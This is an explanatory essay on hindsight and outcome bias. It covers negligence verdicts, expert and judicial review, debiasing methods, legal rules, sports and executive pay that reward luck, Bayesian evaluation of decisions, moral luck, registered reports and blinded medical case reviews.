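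The experiment also does not show which group estimated the risk correctly. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. In that case the committee would be the biased group, but a court would still hold the city to a stricter standard than reasonable people had applied beforehand.

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, looked more closely at the link between probability and blame in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In one scenario, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier and spends this year's flood-protection budget on their kitchens. Either nothing happens, or a flood kills a worker and his two children. Participants who read about the flood assigned the farmer more blame and punishment. They also thought she had less reason to expect a dry year. This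 belief and their judgment that she had been negligent statistically accounted for most of the extra blame, but only about a third of the extra punishment. Correcting people's estimates of risk should therefore help more with findings of negligence than with sentencing.

### Anaesthetists reviewing anaesthetists

Courts often rely on expert witnesses to say what a competent professional would have done, so it matters whether experts can set the outcome aside. Caplan, Posner and Cheney tested this with 112 practising anaesthetists and 21 cases in which patients had been injured (*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, 1991). The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each anaesthetist saw only one version of a case and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

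Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. Because the effect was about the same size in both directions, the reviewers cannot have been reacting only to some fault that the originally severe cases shared. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

All the patients in these cases were harmed, so the differences in ratings came from how severe the harm was. The reviewers did not estimate risk, so this study, like the Dutch one with emergency doctors, cannot separate hindsight bias from outcome bias.

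Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* reports a later talk by Cheney on this work. In a related study, pairs of reviewers who read the same insurance claims agreed only slightly about the care when the injury was temporary. They agreed more when it was permanent, but Cheney's group thought this could be because severe harm pushed both reviewers towards criticism. Two experts who agree after a disaster may therefore share a bias. Cheney concluded that American courts depend too heavily on individual experts and that the profession needed written practice guidelines, though he recognised they would be expensive to produce.

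### Judges

Judges have more practice than jurors at setting facts aside, but they don't always manage it. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, by Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, reports a series of experiments in which judges struggled to disregard information they were legally barred from using.

Oeberst and Goeckenjan gave a criminal negligence case to 84 German judges with between one and eight years of trial experience. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises the results. Judges who knew what harm had followed rated it as more foreseeable than judges who did not, and they found negligence more often. The difference in foreseeability ratings statistically explained the difference in verdicts. The groups differed on foreseeability only when the researchers asked about the specific harm that had occurred. They gave similar answers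 when asked whether some kind of harm had been foreseeable.

Judges did better when ruling on police searches. American police generally need "probable cause" to search, meaning good enough grounds to expect to find evidence. A judge may have to rule on this before a search, when the police ask for a warrant, or after a warrantless search, when the defendant asks the court to exclude what they found. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, gave hypothetical cases of both kinds to 900 state and federal judges. Knowing what a search had found distorted the judges' estimates of how likely it had been to succeed, but they ruled about the same way with or without that knowledge.

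This result is surprising because in an earlier study, students and adults called for jury service were more sympathetic to people suing over an illegal search when the search turned up nothing. One plausible explanation is that judges can use precedents to decide which facts amount to probable cause, without relying on their own sense of the odds. They usually have less guidance on whether an accident was foreseeable. If this explanation is right, a detailed legal test may protect a judge's ruling from hindsight bias even when the judge's beliefs about probability remain biased.

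### Attempts to remove the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias does not seem to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed the research up to 1995 and found that it had not helped to warn people, urge them to try harder, make the task more personally relevant or reward unbiased answers. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest that effort fails because the bias comes from working out why an event happened. People who search for causes give more weight to facts that fit the outcome, so thinking harder along the same lines can strengthen the impression that the outcome was foreseeable.

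Asking people to explain how things could have turned out otherwise has worked better. In the successful studies that Kamin and Rachlinski describe, participants had to state reasons for other outcomes or list facts that supported them. The Duluth jurors only had to think about alternatives, and nobody checked that they did. Kamin and Rachlinski suggested a verdict form that would require jurors to write the alternatives down. In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) is more optimistic about instructions alone and reports promising results from one that jurors hear in advance.

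Guilbault and colleagues found that, overall, studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not have smaller effects than other studies. That comparison mixes weak methods with strong ones, so some methods could still work.

Kneer and Skoczeń compared three ways to reduce the bias. Asking participants to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome helped somewhat, as did asking them to consider alternative outcomes, but neither method removed the bias. The most effective method was to have an expert tell participants what the probability had been beforehand. In the drawbridge trial, an expert would give jurors P so that they didn't have to estimate it themselves. The expert may also know the outcome and face the same difficulty, but can at least use records and models that existed before the accident.

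Another approach is to help the judge see what the original decision-maker saw. In *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, one group of people looked at blurred photographs and decided whether each contained a human. Evaluators who saw the sharp versions then estimated how many of the first group had guessed that a human was present, and their knowledge of the answer biased these estimates. The bias shrank when the researchers showed the evaluators where the first group had looked. For the missed tumour, a similar aid would show the second doctor which parts of the early X-ray the first doctor had examined.

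In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help. Withholding the outcome from reviewers avoids the problem, but this is seldom possible in a trial.

### Legal rules that limit hindsight

Several rules of American law make verdicts depend less on after-the-fact estimates of risk, though most of them also serve other purposes. When shareholders sue a company's directors over a decision that lost money, the business judgment rule generally limits the court to asking whether the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and were free of conflicts of interest, rather than whether the decision was wise. The court can answer these questions from minutes and memos written at the time. The drawback is that directors who follow a careful procedure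 but choose badly usually escape liability.

In medical malpractice, courts have traditionally compared a doctor's conduct with the customary practice of the profession. Custom develops over many cases before the patient's injury, so it gives the jury a standard that the injury has not influenced. Caplan and colleagues' results suggest that this protection is weaker when the jury learns the custom from an expert who knows about the injury. Custom can also be too lax. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Hand held that an entire industry could fall short of reasonable care.

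Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the use of safety measures taken after an accident to prove negligence. Under this rule, if Duluth had hired a winter operator after the flood, the bakery could not have used the hiring to show that the city had been negligent. The city could reasonably hire an operator because of the flood even if it had been right not to do so before, but a jury might see the hiring as an admission that it should have acted earlier. The rule also avoids discouraging people from making things safer after an accident. Courts may still admit such measures for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

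Courts can also split a trial, so that the jury decides on liability before it hears how badly the plaintiff was hurt. Kamin and Rachlinski cite evidence that this may reduce findings of liability. Since severity alone changed the anaesthetists' ratings, withholding it should remove one source of bias, but jurors still know that something went wrong. The legal scholars Wexler and Schopp proposed keeping the accident itself from the jurors who judge negligence. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only way to eliminate the bias completely, but saw enormous practical difficulties. Jurors can guess that somebody got hurt because there is a trial. Oeberst and Goeckenjan regard such a split as impossible in Germany, partly because a negligence offence requires the court to establish that the conduct caused a foreseeable harm.

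*Finding Error*, an article on hindsight in legal fact-finding, points out that excluding outcomes can also deprive a court of useful evidence about what a defendant knew, especially if he has reason to hide it. The Duluth jurors heard what the city had known, but jurors in real cases may not. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, courts have been inconsistent about when an outcome counts as evidence of a decision's quality.

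### Whether a biased standard still deters

Negligence law is partly meant to make people take worthwhile precautions, and biased verdicts do not always distort that incentive. Suppose Duluth correctly puts the yearly chance of a flood at 5% and knows that a court would find it negligent after any flood. Without an operator, the city would pay an average of $50,000 a year in damages, while an operator would cost $100,000 a year. The city would still save money by going without an operator and paying for the occasional flood, which is also the cheaper choice for society.

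In effect, the court has replaced negligence with strict liability, under which whoever causes an accident pays for it regardless of how careful they were. Strict liability can deter well because the defendant bears the whole cost of its choices and makes them using its own estimate of the risk. The city may fairly resent being called negligent, but it has no reason to spend more on safety than the risk justifies.

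This argument becomes weaker when a stricter precaution would protect the defendant from liability altogether. Imagine a more dangerous bridge with three options, where a flood still costs $1,000,000:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Chance of a flood | Expected flood damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | $0 | 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Part-time operator | $50,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $150,000 |
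| Full-time operator | $120,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $170,000 |

The part-time operator is the best choice. Moving to a full-time one costs another $70,000 and prevents only $50,000 of expected damage. But a court that doubles the probabilities in hindsight will think the change would have prevented $100,000 of damage, and will find the city negligent for not making it. A part-time operator would then cost the city $150,000, including damages, while a full-time operator would cost $120,000 with no liability. The city hires the full-time operator, and society spends $20,000 a year too much. Under true strict liability, the city would pay for floods in either case and would choose the part-time operator. A moderately biased court can therefore distort precautions more than one that holds the defendant liable every time.

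Kamin and Rachlinski expected this kind of overspending on safety. Bigus and Georgiou (2025), in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of auditors, who check companies' accounts. Auditors who expect judges to be biased are likely to put in more effort than is worthwhile. Capping damages or limiting liability to gross negligence generally fails to correct this efficiently.

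Doctors may have to pay damages when an operation fails, but they don't receive the extra years of life when it succeeds. A surgeon who expects a lawsuit after every death could therefore refuse the bypass patient an operation that was worth the risk to him.

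## Football shots that hit the goalpost: when an outcome is evidence about a decision

Unlike courts, which usually judge a defendant once, a football manager judges the same players every week and loses matches by judging them badly. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, tested whether managers reward luck anyway. They used shots that hit the goalpost to compare successes and failures that differed only by chance.

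A ball that strikes the post or crossbar can bounce into the goal or back out, and a few centimetres often decide which. In The Conversation, the researchers say they collected more than 13,000 such shots. They compared the ones that went in with ones from a similar place on the pitch that stayed out. Comparing all goals with all misses would not have worked, because better players score more often and managers have good reason to pick them. Players who scored off the post did not differ significantly in average performance from those who hit it and didn't score.

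According to UTS (2019), the Sydney university where Page was a professor, the lucky scorers got higher ratings from journalists and fans and significantly more playing time in the next match. Luck helped most when the goal was critical to the result and when the player was up and coming rather than established. Managers know less about a newer player, so they should give more weight to real evidence about him, but a lucky bounce is not evidence about either kind of player.

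The ratings are easier to defend than the selections. A fan who rates a player's match may be rating how much he contributed, and a goal is a contribution however it went in. But that goal won't help the team in the next match. A manager could still have reason to pick the scorer if he thinks goals build confidence, or if dropping the player would anger the fans.

In *Overrewarding Luck and Lucky Streak*, Yashiki (2025) applied the same idea to American baseball, where a long hit is a home run if it clears the outfield wall and an out if a fielder catches it. Of 15,703 hits that came down within 20 feet of the wall between 2015 and 2019, 8,449 were home runs and 7,254 were outs. The two groups of batters had almost identical records, with batting averages of .256 and .257 for the season so far. Yet those who hit home runs were about five percentage points more likely to start the next game.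 Their advantage shrank over time but lasted at least ten games. It was larger for white players than for players from racial minorities, and smaller under experienced managers.

The outfield wall gives a rougher comparison than the goalpost, because a home run in this sample may have travelled up to 40 feet farther than an out. The home run could therefore be weak evidence that the batter was hitting well that week, even if his record was no better.

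### Basketball coaches after close games

Coaches also have to judge their own decisions. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price studied line-up changes in the NBA, North America's main professional basketball league. One of the researchers reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that they used data from over 20,000 games. Coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

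The size of a defeat is useful information, and coaches reasonably make more changes after heavy losses. But teams that lose by one point and teams that win by one point have nearly the same record over the five games before and the five games after. The chance of a change still drops abruptly between a one-point loss and a one-point win, whereas it would fall smoothly as the margin improved if coaches responded only to the margin.

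Free throws, the unguarded shots a team gets after certain fouls, provide another check because a coach can do little about whether opponents make theirs. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters in the next game. The effect is small, but opponents' free throws should not have affected the lineup at all. Betting odds did not predict which team would be luckier at the free-throw line, so the coaches probably couldn't have predicted it either.

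Such luck can decide a game. In a basketball game in February 2010, the Detroit Pistons made 10 of 22 free throws and the Los Angeles Clippers made 22 of 24. At the usual success rate of 75%, the Pistons would have made 16.5 and the Clippers 18. Luck therefore gave the Clippers a 10.5-point advantage, and they won by six.

The researchers also modelled the effect of these reactions, and according to BYU, their university, hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team each season. Coaches also changed too little after narrow wins, particularly in games they should have won easily. *Replication* (2023) confirmed the NBA result and found the same pattern in the top women's league, college basketball and the National Football League, though in some cases the pattern had weakened over time.

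### How much one result reveals

The way a shot bounces off the post is almost no evidence of the shooter's skill, because skill barely affects the bounce. Most results depend on both skill and luck, and a judge can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much to learn from them.

Suppose half of a company's managers are good decision-makers, whose projects succeed 70% of the time, and half are poor ones, whose projects succeed 50% of the time. If each group runs 100 projects, the good managers have 70 successes and 30 failures, while the poor ones have 50 of each. A judge who knows only how one project turned out should calculate:

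- After a success, the probability that the manager is good is 70 / (70 + 50) = 58%.
- After a failure, it is 30 / (30 + 50) = 37.5%.

A success therefore moves the judge's estimate about 8 points from 50%, and a failure moves it 12.5 points the other way. A failure has the larger effect because failures are less common here. The judge can learn more from a longer record, provided that luck varies from one project to the next.

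The starting estimate matters as well. If the company chose its managers so carefully that 95% were good, one failure would lower the probability that a manager was good only to 92%. Dismissing every manager who failed once would then remove mostly good ones.

People tend to infer too much from single results. In experiments, Hong and Henrich (2026, *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*) found that people attribute success and failure too much to skill or effort and too little to chance. Someone who judged the company's managers this way would act as if the success rates of good and poor managers were further apart than 70% and 50%.

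### When the result adds nothing

The calculation changes once the judge can see what the manager chose. Suppose that on every project the manager chooses between a strong plan, which works 80% of the time, and a weak plan, which works 40% of the time. Good managers pick the strong plan three times in four and poor managers once in four. Good managers then succeed 70% of the time (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%) and poor managers 50% of the time (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40%), the same rates as before.

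| What the judge knows | Probability that the manager is good |
|---|---|
| Nothing about this project | 50% |
| It succeeded | 58% |
| It failed | 37.5% |
| She chose the strong plan, and it succeeded | 75% |
| She chose the strong plan, and it failed | 75% |
| She chose the weak plan, and it succeeded | 25% |
| She chose the weak plan, and it failed | 25% |

Once the judge knows which plan the manager chose, the result adds no evidence about her, because a strong plan works 80% of the time whoever chose it. The 80% appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancels out. If a weak plan succeeds, a judge who sees only the success would think slightly better of the manager, even though her choice of plan is good evidence against her.

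The result would still matter if good managers chose the weak plan only when they had private information that it would work. It would also matter if good managers carried out their plans better, but it would then reflect their execution as well as their choice. The same problem arises with footballers, because the result of a shot reflects how well the player kicked as well as whether he was right to shoot.

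As Baron and Hershey argue, outcomes are most useful when the judge lacks much of what the decision-maker knew. They discuss a study by Mitchell and Kalb (1981), in which nurses read about poor nursing, such as leaving a bed rail down. The outcome affected both how responsible they held the nurse and how likely they thought the harm had been. These effects may be partly hindsight bias, but a fall could also suggest that the patient was not alert or slept restlessly, which the nurse on duty could have noticed.

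Baron and Hershey add that an outcome is no evidence of what the decision-maker wanted. They consider the habit of judging by results mostly harmless, but worrying when a severe punishment or an important choice, such as an election, depends on the judgment.

They returned to the subject in 1992 and criticised other research on judgment by outcomes for not showing that it was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that researchers could study the practice without settling that question. He also accused them of a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that because A implies B, B implies A. A judge would commit it by reasoning that poor decisions usually fail, this one failed, and so it was probably poor. Bayes' rule avoids the fallacy by also taking into account how common good decisions are and how often they fail. In the company where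 95% of managers are good, a failure raises the probability that the manager is poor, but that probability is still very low.

### Paying for results

An employer who sets pay wants to encourage future effort as well as judge past effort. According to economist Bengt Holmström's 1979 informativeness principle, pay should depend on any signal that adds information about a worker's effort. If the employer can't see the effort, profit may be such a signal. But tying pay to profit exposes the worker to luck, and most people would prefer a guaranteed $10,000 to a coin toss for $20,000. An employer who offers the coin toss has to pay more on average, which makes sense only if the risk encourages effort.

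Yashiki gives the formal condition for ignoring an outcome. The best pay for each combination of outcome and signal depends on the ratio p′/p, where p is the probability of that combination and p′ is the rate at which p changes as effort increases. If the ratio is the same for success and failure once the employer has seen the signal, pay should not depend on the outcome.

For a football club, the signal could be that a shot hit the post. Suppose extra practice raises the share of a player's shots that go in off the post from 1% to 1.1%, and the share that hit it and stay out from 4% to 4.4%. Both rise by a tenth, so once the club knows the ball hit the post, whether it went in is no further evidence of how much he practised. A bonus for the goal would add risk to his pay without giving him any more reason to practise.

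These ratios resemble the ones in Bayes' rule, but the employer may not need to infer anything from the result. Under a well-designed contract, the employer can predict how hard the worker will try. It still has to pay the bonus for success, because the promise of that bonus makes the effort worthwhile.

In Brownback and Kuhn's die game, principals saw the agent's effort exactly but still punished bad luck, which they had no reason to do under the informativeness principle. The estimates suggest that this weakened the agent's incentive to be generous. Each extra winning number the agent bought reduced the punishment by $0.36 when principals saw the roll first, compared with $0.57 when they didn't. The second figure is 58% higher, although the paper's summary describes punishment as twice as responsive. The difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

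Each number cost the agent 50 cents. When principals saw the roll, buying one saved the agent about 47 cents, including about 11 cents on average from making a win more likely. A purely selfish agent would therefore have bought none. When the roll was hidden, buying a number saved 57 cents, so it was worthwhile.

Principals rarely protected themselves from the bias. When they could keep the roll hidden until they had decided on the punishment, about 90% looked at it first if looking was free, and 30% did so even when it cost 25 cents. Agents understood the bias better. When they controlled what the principal saw, they revealed 85% of winning rolls but only 46% of losing ones.

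Rewarding luck can also encourage a worse choice. The economist Moritz Loewenfeld studies choices between two gambles, one of which is clearly better but pays less in most cases. Suppose gamble A pays $7 if a die lands on one, and otherwise a dollar less than the number rolled, while gamble B pays the number rolled. A's possible payoffs are $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $7, and B's are $1 to $6, so A is at least as likely as B to pay any given amount or more. Yet B pays more on five rolls out of six. If an employer gives a bonus whenever the chosen gamble pays more than the other, an employee who wants the bonus should choose B. Loewenfeld's model predicts that outcome bias can lead employers to reward the choice they like least, even when they can see what the employee chose.

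### Executives paid for luck

Company boards have more at stake than players in a laboratory, and they can often measure luck. An oil company's profits depend on the world oil price, which its chief executive does not control. The board can estimate how much of the profit came from the oil price and base the chief executive's bonus on the rest. Yet Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) found that oil executives' pay rose when higher oil prices increased their companies' profits.

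Amore and Schwenen, in *The Value of Luck in the Labor Market for CEOs*, found that luck at one company made chief executives more likely to move to another and to become both chief executive and chairman there. Lucky executives also earned more at the new company, even compared with others in its industry.

This gives boards a possible defence, since a company may have to match rivals' higher offers to keep a lucky executive. But that explains one company's decision by assuming that other companies overvalue luck. Amore and Schwenen found that lucky executives tended to join companies that faced less competition and received less attention from financial analysts, which suggests that weak scrutiny may allow the mistake to persist. Another defence is that executives choose how exposed their companies are to the oil price. A board should reward a well-judged bet on rising prices, but it can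 judge the bet by the forecasts and plans of the time instead of paying for every rise.

### Blame and moral luck

Some philosophers argue that luck has a legitimate place in moral judgment. The modern debate began in 1976, when Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel each published a paper titled *Moral Luck*.

Nagel starts from the principle that people deserve moral judgment only for what they control, then shows how often ordinary judgments break it. A lorry driver who has neglected his brakes is somewhat at fault even if nothing happens, but if a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, people blame him for a death. Nagel finds no easy solution, because luck also affects people's characters and the situations they face, so applying the principle strictly would leave almost nothing to judge.

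Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art in Tahiti. He argues that only success could justify the choice, and the painter can't know beforehand whether he will succeed. According to Williams, the choice turns out to be wrong if the painter reaches Tahiti and fails for lack of talent, but an injury on the voyage that ends his career would not show that it was wrong.

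The injury is like a shot bouncing off the post, because we learn nothing about the painter from it. We do learn something about him if he lacks talent, but someone rating his decision would still ask how likely success looked from his early work. Williams would reject that test because he doubts that any calculation made in advance could justify what the painter did to his family.

Critics such as Norvin Richards reply that two equally careless drivers deserve the same blame, and that an accident only gives other people better evidence of the carelessness. Michael Zimmerman adds that the unlucky driver is responsible for more things, including a death, without being more blameworthy. Their view is consistent, but it requires people to blame the lucky driver as harshly as the unlucky one, which few do. The law, too, often treats the lucky more leniently. Brownback and Kuhn note that Oregon's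 minimum sentence is 10 years for attempted aggravated murder and 25 years for murder, although the difference between an attempt and a killing may be a matter of aim or luck.

A person can accept moral luck without accepting outcome bias, because blaming a person and rating a decision serve different purposes. The driver who killed a child may owe the family an apology and compensation, while the lucky driver owes them nothing. But both drivers made the same mistake and need the same advice about their brakes. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes play no direct role in the advice one would give before a decision.

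One of their participants defended counting outcomes by writing, "I don't respect doctors who are responsible for people's death". Someone who believes in moral luck could accept this as a reason to withhold respect, but it is a poor reason to rate the bypass decision lower. The next patient with the same condition and odds would have just as much to gain from the operation.

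## Registered reports and blinded case reviews: judging before the outcome is known

In Brownback and Kuhn's die game, players who had to choose a punishment before seeing the roll could not punish bad luck. In outcome-blind evaluation, the judge likewise assesses a decision, plan or study without knowing its outcome, because someone has withheld it or it does not exist yet. Courts can seldom work this way, but scientific journals and hospitals can.

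Designing a study is a decision under uncertainty. A careless study may produce a striking result by chance while a careful one finds nothing, so a journal that prefers striking results partly rewards luck. This preference also misleads readers. In Retraction Watch's *We're blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?* (2016), the political scientist Mike Findley imagines 100 tests of a hypothesis, of which only the last finds an effect. If journals publish only that one, the hypothesis looks well supported.

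The preference for positive results can also affect how researchers design their studies. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. In 93% of them, the researchers claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak versions of those methods.

### How a registered report works

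A registered report is a paper that a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists.

| Step | What happens | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Authors send in their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data | Authors passing off a hypothesis they thought of afterwards as a prediction |
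| First-stage review | Reviewers assess the question and the methods, and can ask for changes | Reviewers judging the design by its result, or finding a flaw too late to fix it |
| Acceptance in principle | The journal promises to publish whatever the result, if the authors follow the plan | Editors rejecting disappointing results, and authors not bothering to submit them |
| Data collection and analysis | Authors carry out the plan and need the editor's approval for even minor changes | Authors trying different analyses until one gives the result they want |
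| Second-stage review | Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and interpreted the results responsibly | Authors overstating their findings, and reviewers rejecting the study because they dislike the result |

Suppose a team tests whether a phone app improves sleep and measures sleep in ten ways. If the app does nothing, each measure has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" effect under the usual statistical threshold. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In an ordinary paper, the team could report only that measure. In a registered report, the team has to name its main measure in advance. It can still report an unexpected effect on another measure, but has to label that analysis as exploratory.

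Preregistration alone is weaker than a registered report. A plan published in advance constrains the researchers, but reviewers still see the results before the journal decides, so they can favor positive findings. Results-free review of finished studies has the opposite weakness, because the reviewers don't know the results but the researchers may.

### What registered reports have changed

Scheel (2019), in *Positive result rates in psychology*, compared registered reports with a random sample of ordinary psychology papers that contained a phrase like "test the hypothesis". She recorded whether each paper's results at least partly supported its first hypothesis. In the final figures, which Scheel and colleagues published in 2021, 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported support, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports (cited in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*).

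Good hypotheses alone can't explain the first figure. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would support only 80% of them, and many psychology studies have a lower chance. Counting partial support raises the figure somewhat, but unpublished failures and flexible analysis probably explain much of the rest.

The gap between the two formats is harder to interpret. In Scheel's earlier count, 42 of 68 registered reports repeated previous studies, while none of the ordinary papers did. Researchers may choose to repeat findings they doubt. Among the 26 registered reports of original work, 54% supported their hypothesis (95% confidence interval roughly 35% to 71%), still far below the 96% for ordinary papers. Researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier ideas.

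The rate at which articles support their hypotheses also varies by field and counting method. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, found that 55.5% of 1,206 articles with a hypothesis supported it, although only about a tenth of the articles in the full sample were preregistered.

A lower success rate does not show that registered reports are better studies. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a more direct test, in which Courtney Soderberg, Tim Errington and colleagues asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers on 19 criteria. About half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the rest covered similar topics in the same journals.

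Each reviewer read one paper of each kind in random order. They rated the question and methods on eight criteria before reading the results, so the results could not influence those ratings. They then rated the analysis and findings on seven more criteria and gave four overall ratings. Registered reports averaged higher on all 19 ratings. The advantage was substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis, but slight and uncertain for the novelty of the question.

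Using the same lead authors partly answers the objection that the format attracts better researchers, but those researchers may still have saved their most careful projects for it. The Center for Open Science, which ran the study, also promotes the format. In 2022, Nosek et al. proposed a randomised trial in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, which would deal with the selection problem.

Recent reviews are favourable but cautious. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a conference presentation on psychology, found limited evidence of better study quality and reporting of negative results, and called for more research on how reviewers carry out the process. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* covered a wider range of reforms and found only five randomised experiments among 105 studies.

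A plan also helps only if somebody checks that it was followed. Peter Clayson's team examined 92 published papers on brain recordings that had begun as preregistrations or registered reports, and only 15 had fully kept to the registered details, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Clayson attributes this mainly to busy researchers not reporting small changes, and does not suggest fraud. *RegCheck* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing papers with their registrations, cites evidence that very few editors and reviewers look at registrations during peer review.

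### A journal that reviewed papers without results

In 2015, the journal *Comparative Political Studies* tried a looser version of the idea for a special issue. *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) is the guest editors' account of the trial. They invited both plans for future studies and finished papers with the results removed, and received 19 submissions. One author withdrew, the editors rejected eight submissions without review, and reviewers assessed the other ten. The journal accepted three, and neither the editors nor the reviewers saw any results until after that decision.

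One of the three papers tested whether images of rulers increase support for the government in the United Arab Emirates, and found no evidence that they do. The researchers told The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, that they were relieved their work would still count. They said reviewers had improved the experiment before it began, but early acceptance had discouraged the research team from making useful changes later.

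Findley and colleagues had feared that authors would submit long lists of hypotheses so that at least one was bound to succeed. Reviewers noticed such lists and rejected them. They also paid more attention than usual to whether the methods tested the theory. One reviewer, Matt Winters, told The Monkey Cage that the exercise made him think about how much persuasive writing built around results could sway him. He added that grant committees already have to judge research without results.

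Reviewers struggled most to decide which negative results would be worth publishing. Some felt that nobody would learn anything from disproving an implausible theory. Others thought the proposed test was too far removed from the theory, so a negative result would only show that the test was inadequate.

Before a study begins, a reviewer can calculate how much a negative result would lower the chance that the hypothesis is true. Suppose the reviewer gives the hypothesis a 50% chance, and the study has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the study would detect a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result lowers the hypothesis's chance to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95), or about 10%. If it would detect one only 30% of the time, the hypothesis's chance falls only to 42%, and the reviewer can ask for a larger sample. The calculation doesn't help with a theory that nobody believed to begin with.

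The guest editors disagreed about whether the format would discourage bold new theories. They also received no qualitative studies, such as ethnographies, in which researchers often develop their hypotheses while studying the material. Such projects may be impossible to describe fully without their findings.

The journal's permanent editors, Ben Ansell and David Samuels, were more critical. They told The Monkey Cage that authors could rewrite a design to fit their findings and then remove the findings, and that some reviewers refused to believe the papers were results-free. Reviewers also lost the chance to question the data before the journal decided. This is a stronger objection to removing results from finished papers than to registered reports, where the first review happens before the data exist and a second follows once they are collected.

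Ansell and Samuels also argued that the value of much important research depends on what it finds. Readers do have good reason to value a cure more than a failed drug. But if a journal decides whether to publish a study based on its finding, readers can no longer tell how often the drug failed. *Comparative Political Studies* did not keep the format, though another journal in the field planned to offer it as an option.

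### Case files that stop at the decision

A hospital can hide the outcome of a case from the reviewer. Someone else can remove everything recorded after the decision or replace the ending with a neutral one, such as "the patient was admitted to the ward". In the experiment by van Sassen and colleagues, the two versions of each case differed only at the end, so deleting the last paragraph would have hidden the outcome. Real files take more work to blind because later test results, letters and even the name of the ward can reveal what happened.

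Medical schools can use the same approach in teaching. *Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach* describes classes where neither the students nor the teachers leading the discussion knew how the case ended. The teachers therefore had to reason from incomplete information, as doctors do.

In the two Dutch emergency cases, doctors who didn't know the outcome distinguished good care from poor care best, if the researchers' quality labels were right. Among these doctors, the share who called the care adequate was 76 percentage points higher in the abdominal case, where care was good, than in the chest pain case, where it was poor. The difference was 64 points among doctors who read good outcomes and 39 among those who read bad ones.

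Knowing that a case ended well can also bias reviewers. In the chest pain case, Plaum and colleagues found that doctors put the chance of a bad outcome at 38% when told the outcome was good, 49% when told no outcome and 62% when told it was bad. Reviewers who know that a patient recovered may therefore underestimate the danger and overlook a mistake.

Knowing the outcome can change how many mistakes reviewers find as well as their overall rating. Van Sassen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors found twice as many errors in an ambiguous case when the diagnosis proved wrong as when it proved right, although the reasoning was identical. The St Emlyn's blog post *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* summarises a study by Banham-Hall and Stevens in which reviewers rated care for a headache as poor if the patient died but adequate if the patient recovered. A chest pain case showed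 no such effect. Banham-Hall and Stevens warn that hospitals with a legal duty to be open about mistakes may wrongly tell families that an error caused a death.

Withholding the outcome might not make reviewers agree more. Cheney's group suspected that knowing about severe harm pushes all reviewers towards criticism. If so, withholding the outcome could make their ratings fairer but lower their agreement, so agreement alone is a poor way for a hospital to judge whether blinding works.

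### What doctors say when they learn of a death

In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) listened to groups of doctors in north-west England and north Wales discuss a psychiatric case based on a real homicide investigation. Halfway through, the researchers told each group one of three outcomes: the patient had killed himself, he had killed someone else, or nothing had gone wrong.

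The doctors kept the treatment plans they had favoured, but their accounts of the case changed. Those who learned of a homicide began to highlight passages about the danger to others, which they had paid less attention to before. Those who learned of a suicide said they had been too sensitive to the risk to others. Those who learned that nothing had gone wrong viewed the original care much more favourably. The doctors also built stories to explain the outcome, and became less sure of their own plans when it surprised them.

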